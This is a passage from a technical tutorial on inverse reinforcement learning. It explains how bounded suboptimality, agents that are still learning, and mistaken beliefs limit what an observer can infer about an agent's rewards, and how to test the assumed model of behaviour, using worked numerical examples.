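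Behaviour can leave the right policy ambiguous even when the observer knows the correct discount function. Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of the three agents for tasks that end within a fixed time. They prove that the behaviour of such an agent generally can't determine what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount function would do. This holds in every environment where actions affect the next state, unless the two discount functions give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. A program meant to help people act on their long-term interests therefore can't infer the right policy from their behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate leave to future work what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

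### Allowing the agent to fall short

An observer can weaken the assumption of perfect optimisation by allowing for a limited amount of error. In the fruit example, suppose each choice may fall short of the best by up to 0.1. The two tests become

a ≥ b − 0.1 and a ≥ c/2 − 0.1

and the lowest possible value of a − c is now −0.6, when a = 0.4 and c = 1. The range grows from [−0.5, 1] to [−0.6, 1], and the guarantee weakens from 0.75 to 0.8. The careless agent with values (0.42, 0.2, 1) is back in the feasible set. The table shows the effect of other allowances.

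| Allowed shortfall | Estimate of a − c | Probability of taking the apple for the agent | Worst-case regret | Bonus beyond which the agent must take the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 ± 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 ± 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 ± 0.875 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 ± 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

With an allowance of 0.5, we can no longer infer anything about a − c from the refused coin toss. The last column rises twice as fast as the allowance because the agent may have made a mistake in the observed choices and may make another in the new one. For the same reason, with an allowance of 0.1 we can't even be sure that the agent will choose the apple from the menu {apple, banana} unless we add a bonus of more than 0.2.

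Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this idea to several imperfect agents who share a reward function. The observer declares a maximum shortfall for each agent's policy, finds the reward functions compatible with it, and takes the intersection. Adding an agent can never enlarge the set. It is certain to shrink it if

declared shortfall < α / n

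where n is the number of state-action pairs that the earlier agents visited, and α is the share of its discounted time that the new agent spends on others. With α = 0.2 and n = 50, the shortfall would have to be below 0.004. This seems strict, but Kim and colleagues scale the rewards of all state-action pairs to add up to 1, so most of them are tiny.

None of the agents has to be nearly optimal if together they cover enough of the task. In one experiment, 20 agents crossed a grid containing 20 portals, and each agent knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward. This shortfall decreased from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with all 20, while with maximum entropy IRL it stayed at about 0.55. The researchers tested the inferred reward on the grid where the agents had acted, so the result doesn't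 show how well it would predict behaviour elsewhere.

The guarantees now depend on the declared shortfalls. If one is too small, the set may exclude the true reward function, and if it is too large, the observation narrows the set very little. When the right values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large ones, then lowering them while checking the results on validation data.

### An agent that is still learning

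A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, so their early choices are poor evidence of what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees such an agent's actions but not the rewards it receives.

The first assumption is only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, which leaves less room for mistakes over time. For example, if the total regret after T choices is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, an observer who always names the agent's previous action as the best one will have a total regret at most 1 larger than the agent's own. With several states, the observer names the agent's last action in the current state, and the extra regret is at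 most the number of states.

However, as with a perfect optimiser, the observer can't learn how strong the preferences are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can make the average error in the estimated rewards disappear for every agent of this kind.

They can recover the strength of the agent's preferences by assuming that it is Boltzmann-rational, with a known noise level, and acts on estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then set the sum of the rewards to a fixed value and compute them from the action frequencies, as for other noisy agents. If the agent's total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, as long as no action becomes too rare. But this approach depends on a particular kind of noise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know its rewards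 exactly, which makes the model a doubtful description of people.

### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

An agent may also choose badly because it is wrong about what its actions lead to. If our agent thought the coin would land in its favour with probability q, refusing the toss would show only that a ≥ qc. The range of a − c would then be [q − 1, 1]. If we know that q is at least 0.4, the range is again [−0.6, 1], so this uncertainty widens the range as much as allowing a shortfall of 0.1 does. If q could be anything, the range is [−1, 1].

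Rawat and Rust explain why it is hard to estimate beliefs and preferences together. In our earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, the 300 numbers in the policy already couldn't determine the rewards, and the agent's beliefs about the next state add 40,000 unknown probabilities. Economists usually estimate the true probabilities from data and assume that the agent's beliefs match them, an assumption called rational expectations. If the assumption is wrong, the observer will mistake the agent's false beliefs for preferences.

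The alternative is to study a task where the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues, who in 2025 inferred what professional tennis players believe about serving to different sides. Anderson's team assumed that a player receives a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and that players' beliefs follow a fairly simple formula.

An observer can combine the two approaches by using known rewards to learn the agent's beliefs, then using those beliefs to learn the unknown rewards. We could offer our agent a choice between a guaranteed payment worth 0.2 and a toss of the same coin for a payment worth 0.5. If it finds them equally good, q = 0.4. This works only if the agent has the same beliefs about the coin when it is playing for a cherry.

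According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

### Checking the model

The most obvious sign that the assumed link is wrong would be an empty feasible set, but if the agent is assumed to be a perfect optimiser, the set is never empty because a constant reward fits any behaviour. In the fruit example, the triple (0, 0, 0) would still fit if the agent took the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple. A noisy model can be just as hard to refute. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence for the model.

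An agent's choices can contradict each other when they involve known payments. Suppose the agent takes an apple over a cherry plus a payment worth 0.25, and later takes a plain cherry over an apple. The first choice requires a ≥ c + 0.25 and the second requires c ≥ a, so no triple fits both. To reconcile them, we would have to allow a shortfall of at least 0.125. Finding the smallest allowance that makes the set non-empty is a useful general test of how badly the model fails. It gives only a minimum, since an agent can make larger mistakes without contradicting itself.

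We can also test the behaviour model directly by offering the agent two payments of known value. An agent that takes 0.3 instead of 0.4 gets 0.1 less than it could have. An agent that always takes the smaller payment looks anti-rational, but only if we assume that it likes payments, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

For noisy agents, we can use a second environment to test the assumed link between reward and behaviour. In the earlier example of two rooms whose buttons somebody exchanges, the redundant fourth equation gives a condition that the data must meet if the agents are soft-optimal with the same rewards and the same λ. The odds that the agent presses button A in room x, multiplied by the odds in room y, must be the same before and after the exchange. If the agent presses A 60% of the time in both rooms before the exchange, the product is 1.5 × 1.5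 = 2.25. If it presses A 80% of the time in room x and 50% in room y afterwards, the product is 4 × 1 = 4, and no reward function explains both policies under these assumptions. The discount factor cancels, so we can't use the test to check whether we have it right.

The check closest to the observer's real task is to hold out one environment, forecast the agent's behaviour there, and compare the forecast with what happens. For the driver, the held-out environment is days with roadworks. If we forecast that the driver will set out on 71% of such days, we expect about 18 trips in 25 days. Seeing only 12 would be strong evidence that the reward function, the behaviour model or both are wrong. We should also compare the forecast's log-loss with the log-loss from repeating the old frequencies. If the old frequencies do better, the inferred reward function has made the forecast worse.
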